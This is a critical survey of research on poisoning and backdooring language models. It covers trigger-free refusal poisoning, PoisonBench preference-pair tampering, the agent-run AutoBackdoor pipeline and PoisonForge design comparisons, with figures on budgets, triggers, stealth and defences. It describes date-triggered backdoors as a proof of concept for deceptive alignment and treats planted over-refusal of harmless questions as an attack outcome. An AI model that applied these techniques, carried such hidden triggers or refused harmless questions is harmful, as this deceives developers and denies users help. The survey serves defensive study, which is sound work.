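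The most detailed later test, *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, uses an attack that needs no trigger. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject, such as men, lawyers or the US Democratic Party. They also included the same questions about other groups, with answers, so that the models would learn to refuse the subject and not the type of question. When refusals made up 12% of 10,000 training examples, four models refused about 88% to 90% of targeted questions and around 2% of unrelated ones. When refusals made up only 2% of the examples, Llama-2-7B still refused 68% of targeted questions. A narrower target needed far fewer poisoned examples. When the refusals covered only one party's healthcare policy, 20 examples (0.2% of the data) produced refusal rates of 73% on Llama-2-7B and 76% on Llama 3.1-8B.

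These budgets are much smaller than AutoPoison's, but the training was much longer. Al Mamun and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, so a 2% budget means training on 200 refusals 100 times each, or 20,000 in all. AutoPoison's largest budget comes to 15,600 over three epochs. Their attacker also controls the number of epochs, because the attacker trains a LoRA adapter and publishes it for others to use, while someone who only contributes data has no such control.

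The planted refusals partly survived later training. After 150 epochs on 1,000 clean examples about cricket, Llama-2-7B still refused 19% to 27% of targeted questions. A medical chatbot built on a model trained with 1% poisoned data refused 23% of questions from patients of one chosen ethnicity, but rarely refused the same questions from other patients.

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusal is cheap to teach because an aligned model already knows how to do it. They measure the cost by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has to move. Raising the probability of refusal from p to α costs at least

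$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

Suppose the attacker wants a behaviour to appear 90% of the time. If the model already shows it in 1% of its answers, the required change is about 3.8 (in natural logarithms). If it starts at one in a million, the required change is about 12.1. Teaching new content may require a further change to what the answers say. The argument holds when refusal starts out at least as likely as the rival behaviour. The paper also treats the further change as enough by itself for the argument to hold. This is a mistake, because a very rare refusal can still require more change than a common behaviour with slightly altered wording. The formula also doesn't give the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, though, teaching Llama-2-7B to refuse took smaller weight updates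 than teaching it unfamiliar answers.

A filter that deletes high-loss examples should do badly against refusals if the model already assigns them high probability. Al Mamun and colleagues tested Wan and colleagues' loss filter after six epochs of training. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, no better than chance. But the filter had also stopped working by six epochs in Wan and colleagues' own experiments, so the result doesn't show that refusals are harder to filter than other poison. A fair comparison would apply the filter after two epochs, when it had worked for Wan and colleagues.

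Few known tests of refusal poisoning use models from 2025 or 2026. The newest model targeted in the studies above is Llama 3.1-8B, from 2024. In most recent work on poisoning, the attacker wants to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes that aim among its four attacks but has no over-refusal attack, and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) lists refusal only as something for attackers to defeat. The nearest recent test, in *Rapid Poison* (2026), targets a classifier that flags harmful queries. After poisoning, the classifier flagged 98% of harmless queries that named one chatbot and 18.8% of similar queries about a competitor. If a developer put such a classifier in front of a chat model, users would get refusals even if the chat model itself was not poisoned.

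## Poisoning preference data in PoisonBench

Preference training gives a model pairs of responses with the better one marked, whereas instruction tuning gives it one response per question to imitate. Tingchen Fu and colleagues built *POISONBENCH* to test what happens when an attacker tampers with a few per cent of these pairs. The October 2024 version covered 21 models, and a 2025 revision added a larger one. The models have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the results on budgets and triggers are more useful today.

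### From one response to a pair

The main experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

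Here π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor.

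A poisoned instruction example directly raises the probability of a response that names the brand, while a poisoned preference pair only teaches the model to rank that response above another. Fu and colleagues compared the two by planting the same four names in both kinds of data. On the small model Phi-2, poisoned instruction data raised the rate of mentions by an average of 86 percentage points, and poisoned pairs raised it by 3.6. The gap was smaller on Llama-3-8B (95 points against 43) and smaller still on Qwen-1.5-14B (97 against 82).

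### Two kinds of poisoned pair

In the content-injection test, GPT-4o-mini revises the preferred response so that it mentions Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The attacker also adds a trigger t, a short everyday question, to the end of the prompt and leaves the rejected response unchanged. The triple (x, y_w, y_l) thus becomes (x + t, y_e, y_l), where y_e is the revised response. The data come from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, and the attacker may poison 3% of these, or 4,824. Fu and colleagues discard any revision that lacks the target's name, a check that AutoPoison did not include.

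A reviewer would have little reason to dispute the label on such a pair. A reward model gave the Tesla responses an average score of 59.5, close to the originals' 60.6 and above the rejected responses' 55.3. The poisoning is much more noticeable across the whole dataset, because only 56 of the original preferred responses mention Tesla and the poison adds more than 4,800 that do. The revised responses are also about 37% longer than the originals.

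In the second test, alignment deterioration, the attacker tries to make the model worse in one respect whenever the trigger appears. The attack needs no oracle model, because the attacker only adds the trigger and swaps the labels, which turns (x, y_w, y_l) into (x + t, y_l, y_w). The data come from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The poisoning budget is 5% of the 61,966 pairs, or 3,098.

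To hide the swaps, Fu and colleagues pick pairs whose responses are almost equal overall but far apart on the targeted quality. In the helpfulness test, the response now marked as better averages 2.43 for helpfulness, and the other averages 4.34. Their overall scores are 14.15 and 14.35, so a reviewer who judges overall quality would see little difference between them.

An attacker who can search the whole dataset for the best 5% and edit the prompts has more power than a single hired rater. But Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that an ordinary user can poison preference data with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The user relies on randomness in the model's answers to get the wanted output, then rewards it. The attack planted invented facts and false financial news, and pushed generated code towards insecure practices.

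### How the benchmark scores an attack

For content injection, attack success (AS) and the stealthiness score (SS) are

$$AS = f^{trigger} - f^{clean}, \qquad SS = 1 - |f^{no\text{-}trigger} - f^{clean}|$$

where f is the share of answers that name the target. The first two values of f to appear in these formulas with a trigger label come from the poisoned model, and f^clean comes from a model with the same training on clean data. For alignment deterioration, a reward model's average score r for the targeted quality replaces f, and the first formula becomes AS = r^clean − r^trigger, because the attacker wants the score to fall. Both measures appear in the results multiplied by 100.

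AS rightly subtracts the clean model's rate, but SS overstates stealth for rare names. Llama-3-8B scored 99.53 out of 100 for stealth on Tesla. The clean model named Tesla in 5 of 8,552 test answers, and the 0.47-point shortfall means the poisoned model named it in about 45 without any trigger. A defender with a clean model for comparison could spot this ninefold increase.

Fu and colleagues say that behaviour without the trigger generally changed by less than 2%. Llama-2-13B was a clear exception, naming Starbucks in about 16% of answers without the trigger and 25% with it, so its backdoor was hardly hidden.

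### Results across model sizes

The table gives average AS over the four targets of each test, for the model families that have more than one size.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
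| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

Larger size did not reliably protect against content injection, since the larger model was easier to poison in some families and harder in others. In the deterioration test, the larger models lost more points in every family, but they also started with higher scores. On helpfulness, Qwen-2.5-0.5B fell from 46.0 to about 10.3 and Qwen-2.5-14B from 65.1 to about 12.0. Each lost roughly four-fifths of its score, so the rise in AS mostly reflects the larger model's higher starting score.

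The choice of name affected the results as much as the choice of model. Starbucks appeared in 95% of Llama-2-7B's triggered answers, and Tesla in 4%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how often a clean model uses the name, but clean Llama-2-7B almost never used either. Some of these gaps may also come from variation between training runs, since there is only one result for each model and name.

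Successful injection often made the answers worse. When the trigger was present, answers from Qwen-1.5-14B poisoned to mention Trump were judged more helpful than the dataset's original preferred responses 26% of the time, compared with 58% for the clean model. The comparison used only 100 prompts, but a 32-point drop is too large to be chance. Fu and colleagues also checked the tone of the mentions, which Shu et al. had not done. On Llama-3-8B, 68% of the answers that named Starbucks were positive and 5% were negative.

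Attacks on helpfulness and instruction-following did far more damage than attacks on truthfulness and honesty. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points across the models, and honesty by at most 12.

Changing the training algorithm helped only a little. On Llama-2-7B, average AS was 30.0 with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, a variant meant to reduce overfitting. But the IPO model's helpfulness without the trigger differed from its clean counterpart's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO. With rDPO, a variant that allows for wrong labels in the data, AS was still 28.6, probably because rDPO is designed for random errors, whereas the attacker's swaps all come with the same trigger.

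Benchmarks like PoisonBench can show that an attack works but can't rule out a better one. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyze label swaps mathematically, using a simplified form of DPO. In this form, each swap shifts the gradient (the direction and size of the training update) by an amount that does not depend on the model's current parameters. The attacker therefore needs to find a few swaps whose fixed shifts add up to the target. In some cases, Yang and colleagues can certify that no set of K swaps will reach it. Such a guarantee would help a defender, but it does not yet extend to full language models.

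### What happens when the budget falls tenfold

Fu and colleagues varied the budget from 0.01% to 5% for two names on three models, and fitted an equation to each set of results. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where f is the share of triggered answers that name Tesla and r is the poisoned share of the pairs. The paper calls this a log-linear relation. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by the same factor, here about 4.2. The table shows what the equation predicts for the 8,552 test answers.

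| Poison budget | Poisoned pairs | Predicted frequency | Predicted answers naming Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,824 | 4.5% | 382 |
| 0.3% | 482 | 0.093% | 8.0 |
| 0.03% | 48 | 0.063% | 5.4 |
| None | 0 | 0.061% | 5.2 |

Cutting the poisoning budget from 3% to 0.3% divides the predicted frequency by 48. Another tenfold cut makes almost no difference, because the frequency is already close to that of a model trained on clean data.

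Fu and colleagues' own equation contradicts their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. At a budget of 0.01%, or 16 pairs, it predicts less than a tenth of one extra mention in the whole test. That was the lowest budget they tried, and they report no separate result for it. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the claim about small amounts and adds that a small increase in poison can have a disproportionate effect. The equation supports only the claim about small increases, and mainly at budgets of a few per cent.

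The equations are also unreliable at the upper end. For Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14B, the fitted value at 3% is 6.5%, whereas the main test measured about 65%. For Trump on the same model, the equation gives a frequency far above 100% at a budget of 5%. The paper's graph is also confusing because both axes are logarithmic. A straight line on such a graph would be a power law, in which every tenfold cut in the budget divides the frequency by the same factor. If that factor were ten, the 0.3% budget would give 0.45%, about five times the equation's prediction. Neither curve is a reliable basis for setting a safe limit, especially for a dataset of another size, since Fu and colleagues, like Shu et al., never varied the size.

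### Triggers the models had not seen

The everyday question was one of the weaker of the eight triggers Fu and colleagues tried for planting Tesla. On Llama-3-8B it had an AS of 6, while the others ranged from 5 for an emoticon to 97 for an out-of-place word. Triggers that did not fit the conversation tended to work best, though they are presumably also easier to notice in the data. Yi-1.5-9B, the most resistant model in the main test, stayed below 10% for Tesla and Trump even after five epochs, but only with the everyday question as its trigger. A stronger trigger might have given a different result. According to the comparison table in *ToxScreen*, the benchmark also does not vary the trigger's position in the prompt.

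Backdoors also responded to inputs that were not in the training data. Six rewordings of the everyday question lowered Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the exact wording. A defender who guesses roughly the right question may therefore see a weaker version of the planted behaviour.

Date triggers generalized much better to unseen values. Every training prompt in this test included a line stating the current year, with one of two earlier years in clean prompts and one of two later years in poisoned prompts. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness with the earlier years and 27 with the later ones. It scored 28 and 32 with two still later years that were absent from training. Version numbers had a weaker effect, with scores of 50 and 54 for the poisoned versions and 56 for two unseen later ones.

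The poisoned pairs taught the models to behave badly after a certain date, and the models extended the rule to later dates. Fu and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once deployed, but the test does not show any model working out for itself whether it is in training. To detect such poisoning, defenders should include future dates in their test prompts.

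### A related test from 2026

The closest known follow-up, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), tested newer poison on mostly familiar models. It adapted the training pipeline to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI. It poisoned 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs, more than three times the earlier share. The planted view appeared in 30% of targeted answers from Pythia-2.8B and 7% from Qwen2.5-7B, up from 1% for each before preference training. Because the trigger and target changed, these rates do not directly confirm or contradict the 2024 scores.

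Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B gave the poisoned response a higher probability than its rival in 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before training and 99.6% afterwards. Some of this may be memorisation, because the check used the training pairs. DPO's loss could also explain why a model can learn to rank the poisoned response higher without often writing it. If a model gives the poisoned response a probability of one in a billion and its rival one in a million, training can reverse the order by cutting the rival to one in a trillion, and the model will still almost never write the poisoned response. A defender who measures only which response a model prefers could therefore greatly overestimate how often users will see the planted behaviour.

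## Letting an AI agent run the whole test in AutoBackdoor

In AutoPoison and PoisonBench, people still picked the trigger, if there was one, and started each training run. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives these jobs to an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps and builds on its own earlier output. While AutoPoison's oracle only wrote responses, this agent proposes a trigger, writes the instructions and responses, reviews and revises them, and launches the fine-tuning.

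### What happens at each stage

A person first gives the agent a subject, a type of trigger and a target, which is the content the poisoned model should produce. The agent returns a trigger phrase, which must suit the subject and look normal in a user's question. The question must not reveal the target.

In the second stage, the agent takes the trigger, the target and the number of examples wanted, and writes pairs of instructions and responses in small batches. A reviewer, which can be the same model, checks whether the trigger sits naturally in the instruction and whether the response contains the target while still answering the question. The reviewer then accepts each pair, discards it or sends it back for revision, up to three times. Li and colleagues do not report how many pairs failed. They also never trained a model on unreviewed pairs, so the benefit of the review is unknown.

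In the last stage, the agent sets the learning rate, the number of epochs and the poison budget, then starts a LoRA training run. It never sees how the resulting backdoored model behaves, so it cannot notice that a trigger failed and try another, although the paper calls the pipeline "closed-loop". The researchers prepared the test prompts and scored the answers separately. AutoBackdoor therefore automates poisoning the model, and a developer who wanted an agent to run the whole test would have to add the scoring and a model trained on clean data for comparison.

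Someone who only contributes data could not run the fine-tuning, so a developer worried about outside data should treat this stage as a convenience for the tester.

### Success rates at equal budgets

AutoBackdoor has two main tasks. In the brand test, the trigger is an everyday name for a type of business, and the poisoned model should respond to it by recommending McDonald's. In the false-claim test, the model should describe McDonald's as an AI company. Each training set had 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones. Li and colleagues label the 200-example setting 20%, although 200 out of 1,200 is 16.7%. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen-2.5) for three epochs.

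They also tested four designs with hand-picked triggers, using the same budgets and training settings. Two insert an odd word, one inserts a stock phrase, and one uses several triggers. The table averages attack success rates over the three models and, for the hand-made poison, over the four designs.

| Poisoned examples | Brand, agent-made | Brand, hand-made | False claim, agent-made | False claim, hand-made |
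|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 43% | 33% | 40% |
| 50 | 68% | 71% | 71% | 75% |
| 100 | 88% | 89% | 80% | 85% |
| 200 | 95% | 95% | 87% | 92% |

The agent's poison did about as well as hand-made poison in the brand test and slightly worse in the false-claim test. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which describes agent-made backdoors as more effective. Li and colleagues also write that AutoBackdoor beat two of the hand-made designs on Qwen-2.5 with 100 false-claim examples, but their table lists 43.7% for AutoBackdoor and 46.9% and 48.7% for the other two. Gaps this small mean little, because with the 50 test prompts they describe, the standard error is about 4 points for a rate of 90% and 7 points for a rate of 60%.

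Llama-3.1 named McDonald's in 33% of the triggered brand tests before poisoning and 61% after ten poisoned examples, a rise of about 27 points. Qwen-2.5 reached 31% with ten examples, but the paper does not report its rate before poisoning. If that rate was similar to Llama's, the ten examples had no effect. The false-claim test shows the poison's effect more clearly, because a clean model has little reason to mention a restaurant chain when asked about AI companies. With ten examples, the rate on that test was 25% for Llama-3.1, 61% for Mistral and 13% for Qwen-2.5.

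The paper also doesn't give a spillover rate, only GPT-4's grades for the poisoned models' ordinary answers, which were about 7 out of 10. This omission matters more than usual because the trigger is the common name for that type of business. If the model also recommends the brand when a user describes the business in other words, the attack is close to task-level poisoning, and a developer could find it with a list of ordinary product questions.

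For OpenAI's models, the researchers uploaded the agent's data to the company's fine-tuning service by hand. The brand appeared in 47% of GPT-4o-mini's answers after 10 examples and 98% after 100. It appeared in almost 100% of GPT-4o's answers after 200. These results have no clean baseline either.

A third task, peer review, was much harder to poison. Li and colleagues collected 2,247 papers and their reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and tried to make Qwen2.5-14B recommend a strong accept whenever a paper contained the trigger. When the model learned reviewing and the backdoor in the same training run, the attack's success rate stayed below 23%, even with half the data poisoned. When it was trained on clean reviews first and poisoned data second, the success rate was 8% at a 10% poisoning budget and 56% at a 50% budget. Li and colleagues suspect that a short trigger has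 less influence in a very long input.

### Is the agent better than a single prompt?

The experiments leave this unresolved because they do not include AutoPoison. A more serious omission is Virtual Prompt Injection, a 2024 method. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, describe its pipeline, which is the same as AutoPoison's except that it covers only one topic, and that topic is the trigger. AutoBackdoor's comparison includes a method named Virtual Prompt Injection, but that version inserts a fixed phrase into the question. A fair test of the agent would compare it with a single prompt that also uses a natural topic as its trigger, with the same budget and the same model writing the text.

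Some evidence suggests that the model that writes the data matters more than the procedure. Das and colleagues used five methods to make Llama-2-7B negative about a chosen topic, and had another model rate the negativity of its answers from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13. In the basic version of each attack, Virtual Prompt Injection averaged 0.37 and the other four between 0.21 and 0.29. Das and colleagues suspect Virtual Prompt Injection scored higher because GPT-4 wrote its data, while the other methods relied on Llama-2's own text. In *AutoBackdoor*, changing the agent's design made almost no difference: three designs scored 88.9%, 89.7% and 91.4%, a spread of about one test prompt in 50.

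The agent did make the poisoned instructions look more ordinary. GPT-4 rated their naturalness on a five-point scale, and AutoBackdoor's averaged 5.00 in every setting of the two main tasks, compared with 2.0 to 3.7 for the hand-made designs. When asked to pick out poisoned instructions in the brand test, GPT-4 caught nearly all of the hand-made ones with an odd word, 40% to 70% of the other hand-made ones, and 5% to 8% of the agent's.

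Those last figures are less alarming than they look. The paper does not report how often GPT-4 flagged clean instructions, so a 5% detection rate might be no higher or lower than its false alarm rate. GPT-4 also saw only the instructions. A developer checking training data can read the responses too, and those in the false-claim data describe a hamburger chain as an AI company.

### How four defences performed

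Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on 200 poisoned examples, then tried four ways of removing the backdoor. Further fine-tuning used 200 clean examples for two epochs. Pruning set the less important half of the weights to zero. CleanGen compares the model's word choices with those of a second, trusted model and replaces the suspicious ones. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal state changes more consistently from layer to layer. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence, with the four hand-made designs again averaged.

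| Defence | Brand, agent-made | Brand, hand-made | False claim, agent-made | False claim, hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Further fine-tuning | 73% | 74% | 69% | 76% |
| Pruning | 71% | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| CleanGen | 76% | 71% | 90% | 83% |
| CROW | 90% | 78% | 93% | 75% |

None of the four defences worked well against the agent's poison. A perfect defence would bring the brand rate down to the clean model's 33%, and by that standard further fine-tuning removed only a little over a third of the planted effect. But the defences also worked poorly against the hand-made poison. Compared with that poison, the agent's was clearly harder to remove with CROW, perhaps slightly harder with CleanGen, and no harder with fine-tuning or pruning. These results all come from one model at the largest budget.

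The peer-review backdoor was easy to remove. Three epochs of fine-tuning on new clean data cut its success rate from 56% to zero, and it also fell to zero at the smaller budgets. Li and colleagues think a model loses the backdoor as it relearns a complicated skill. If the new data were reviews, a simpler explanation may be that they matched the poisoned task, whereas the clean data in the brand test were general instructions. A developer could check this by fine-tuning the brand model on clean product recommendations.

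Das and colleagues had more success with CROW and CleanGen on topics chosen by hand, even though their attacker could poison up to the entire training set. Both defences reduced the planted bias, but with either a substantial loss of general ability or a lot of extra computation. In *AutoBackdoor*, CROW lowered the grade for ordinary answers in the brand test from 7.18 to 6.42, and CleanGen left it unchanged.

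### Who gains from a cheap poison generator

Producing one backdoored model with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes, including 12 to write and review the data and 5.5 to train the model. Li and colleagues estimated the cost at roughly $0.30 for the graphics processor and $0.02 for calls to GPT-4o-mini, the small model that acted as the agent. The main reason for using an agent is to save human labour, but they did not time a person doing the same job, so the saving is unmeasured. It may be small for the odd-word designs, because a short script can insert a word into existing questions.

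At that price a developer could test a filter against hundreds of attacks, but the benefit depends on how much the attacks differ. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks that hide commands in the text an agent reads, argues that developers reuse the successful attacks from test tools to train and check the next defence, so they learn little from a tool that keeps finding the same attack. AutoBackdoor's evidence of variety is five triggers on Llama-3.1, with success rates from 92% to 97%. All five use the same idea, pairing an ordinary phrase for a type of product or business with a well-known company, so a defence that handled that idea would probably handle them all.

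Attackers can also run AutoBackdoor in 21 minutes. The strongest reason not to worry much is that hand-made poison worked just as well at every budget in the paper's results. AutoBackdoor also doesn't help with an attacker's harder problem, which is getting the data into someone else's training set. But its examples look more natural than hand-made ones, which helps an attacker when a person or a model screens contributions. Defenders benefit only if they run the tests and fix what they find, and an attacker can act before they do.

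Li and colleagues promise to release all their code and data, with three safeguards. They say they ran the experiments in isolation on local or open-source models, release the material only for reproducing results and testing defences, and remove sensitive triggers and model weights first. The first safeguard is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o experiments, which used OpenAI's service. The second doesn't limit who can download the code. The third withholds some material, but a generator can make new triggers, and the paper's appendix prints the prompts and several triggers. This safeguard may hinder defenders who want to repeat the experiment more than it hinders attackers.

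A better compromise would be to publish a fixed, labelled set of poisoned data and give the generator only to vetted testers. Developers could then compare filters on the same examples. But a defence tuned to a public set may fail on new poisoned data, so somebody would still need a working generator. Restricting the generator also may not offer much protection, because a competent programmer could rebuild the pipeline from the paper's description.

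Language models can do similar work for defenders. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had one generate likely triggers for a suspect model, then used them in training to weaken the backdoor. This cut attack success by 76.2% on average. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that inspects the data and resulting models from fine-tuning jobs. The agent caught 50% of hostile jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If 10 jobs in 1,000 were hostile, it would catch five and raise about ten false alarms. Developers need a steady supply of new attacks to improve such a detector, which is the best argument for tools like AutoBackdoor.

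### Replications and later tests

Nobody seems to have independently replicated AutoBackdoor. Promptfoo's *LLM Agent Automates Backdoor Injection*, an entry in a vulnerability database, states that nobody has independently verified the findings.

Most later work with "agent" in its title concerns a different problem. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with AutoBackdoor, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) both study backdoors planted in agents, rather than agents that run the test. The closest successor is the *PoisonForge* benchmark by Sun and colleagues, in which language models also write and check the poison, but the researchers choose the attack designs.

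## Comparing twelve models and many poison designs in PoisonForge

The AutoBackdoor experiments don't show which features of a poisoned example make it effective. Sun and colleagues designed *PoisonForge*, a benchmark from May 2026, to test this. They keep the goal of the attack fixed and vary the design of the poisoned examples and the model trained on them. The attack is trigger-free, task-level poisoning that plants a chosen word, such as the name of a country.

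### What counts as success

*PoisonForge* uses two non-overlapping collections of instructions, one for the targeted task and one for everything else. The attacker's ideal is an attack success rate (ASR) approaching 1 on the first collection and a spillover rate approaching 0 on the second, but this ideal does not set a threshold for success.

The tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of instruction-following tasks. The main target task is writing a poem from a title. The other two are expanding a short summary of an event into a story and writing a story around a list of facts. Each training set has 1,000 clean examples (50 from each of 20 other tasks) and 10 poisoned examples of the target task.

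The two collections never overlap, so those ten are the only examples of the target task that the model trains on. Every poem in the dataset is therefore poisoned, even though the poison is only 1% of the data. With most real datasets, the model would learn from clean poems as well as poisoned ones, and Sun and colleagues did not test such a mixture. Their results apply best to an attacker who contributes examples of a task that nobody else covers.

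The models also learn partly from how the instruction is worded. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), a follow-up about auditing models for this kind of poisoning, tested 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with paraphrased instructions for the target tasks. The median ASR fell from 59% to 47% overall and from 79% to 53% for poems, but did not fall for a dialogue task. If *PoisonForge* tests its models with the dataset's own instructions, as seems likely, its ASR figures for poems are probably higher than they would be for users who word their requests differently.

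### Four choices in designing the poison

| Choice | Settings |
|---|---|
| Kind of planted word | a year, an animal, a place or a person's name |
| Mode | fixed (always the same word) or category (any member of a class, such as Central American countries) |
| Mentions in each poisoned response | one or five |
| Length of each poisoned response | up to 100 words, up to 500, or about 1,000 |

GPT-4o writes each poisoned response. A smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, then scores how naturally the planted word fits, from 1 (seamless) to 10 (awkward), and adds a one-sentence comment that GPT-4o uses in its next attempt. After at most three attempts, the pipeline keeps the best-scoring response that is the right length and mentions the right word the right number of times.

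Sun and colleagues call the results indistinguishable from clean examples, but they didn't test this with a filter or human readers. The claim is hard to believe for some designs. In fixed mode, the planted word appears in capital letters, and a reviewer would probably question a poem that mentions Guatemala five times.

The medium length setting is a maximum, and typical responses are much shorter. Ten poisoned examples at that setting total about 3,000 tokens, or 300 each, which is closer to 200 words than 500. The step from medium to long is therefore much bigger than it appears from the labels.

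At medium length, the benchmark covers all 16 combinations of word, mode and number of mentions. It tests the short and long settings only with a fixed word that appears once. This makes 24 designs, or 864 results across three tasks and twelve models. The paper does not explain how its roughly 550 training runs produced that many results.

PoisonForge trained the models with LoRA for six epochs to let the poison take full effect, except in experiments that tested the training method itself. The choice of six drew on *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, which found that the largest changes in the bigger models came between the third and sixth epochs. A developer who trains for two or three epochs should expect lower rates.

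### Results for the twelve models

The table gives results for the poem task at medium length. The average covers all 16 designs, and the worst case is the result for the design that worked best against each model.

| Model | Average ASR | Worst-case ASR | Average spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% | 72.9% | 0.19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6% | 81.5% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-2-3B | 30.1% | 73.7% | 0.25% |
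| Qwen-3-4B | 33.7% | 84.9% | 0.21% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 1.33% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 80.7% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% | 1.38% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% | 0.16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.8% | 70.8% | 0.25% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.7% | 77.5% | 0.74% |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% | 0.35% |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6% | 91.0% | 0.18% |

The attack success rate (ASR) averages 38.8% across the twelve models, but for eleven of them it exceeds 70% in the worst case. With the right design, ten examples were enough to plant a word in most of a model's poems. Testing a model against only one design could easily miss this vulnerability.

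Both headline figures need some discounting. Poems were the easiest target, and the average ASR was lower for stories expanded from a summary (22.0%) and stories built around facts (12.3%). The worst case is the highest of 16 noisy measurements, so it will tend to be too high. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test on three models with different samples of data, the typical standard error for a single design was about 5 percentage points. Three of the eleven models have worst cases between 70% and 74%, so a rerun could well move one of them below 70%.

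PoisonForge has no baseline trained on clean data for the target tasks, although the follow-up partly fills this gap. On the follow-up's target tasks, the original models used a member of a planted category in at most 3.3% of responses, with a median of zero, so nearly all of the effect in category mode must come from fine-tuning on the poisoned set. The results for the fixed target "birds" are less convincing, because an unpoisoned model also writes about birds in poems.

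Greedy decoding may have hidden some of AutoPoison's effect, but it made almost no difference in *PoisonForge*. On three models, the average ASR was 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with random sampling. A word that appears in a third of poems seems to be common enough to still appear under greedy decoding, but this doesn't show whether the same is true at AutoPoison's rates of a few per cent.

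### Benchmarks and the quality of the poems

Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the poison. Sun and colleagues tested each model before and after poisoning on three multiple-choice benchmarks covering academic knowledge, common sense and science. The scores changed by 1.0 percentage point on average, and about half of the changes were improvements, including the largest, 3.4 points. The paper's table shows a drop of 2.4 points for Gemma-2-9B on the common-sense test, although its conclusion gives the largest drop as 1 point.

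These benchmarks contain no poems, and the comparison used only one poison design. The follow-up tested the target tasks directly. It compared models poisoned with people's names to models trained on the same instructions with the original, clean responses, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2. On poems, the original model scored 1.91 before fine-tuning. The models fine-tuned on clean data scored 0.81 to 0.89 points lower, and each poisoned model scored within 0.10 of its clean counterpart. So fine-tuning itself made the poems much worse, and the poison made little further difference.

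### Where the planted words leaked

Spillover in *PoisonForge* averages 0.47% across models, which the abstract reports as below 0.5%, but it exceeds 1% for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the highest rate for a single design was 6.6%. The models used none of the planted words on the untargeted tasks before fine-tuning, so Sun and colleagues conclude that all the spillover comes from the poison. Without a model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison, however, they cannot rule out that ordinary fine-tuning contributed.

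The average also hides which tasks are affected. *PoisonForge* measures spillover with ten prompts from each of 50 untargeted tasks, so a word that appears in every response on one task and in none on the others would score only 2%. In the follow-up, Sun and colleagues sampled 90 responses on each of 140 other tasks. Of the 36 models poisoned on poems, 16 used the planted content in at least 60% of responses on at least one other task. One of them, whose planted content was years, used it in more than 10% of responses on 106 of the 140 tasks.

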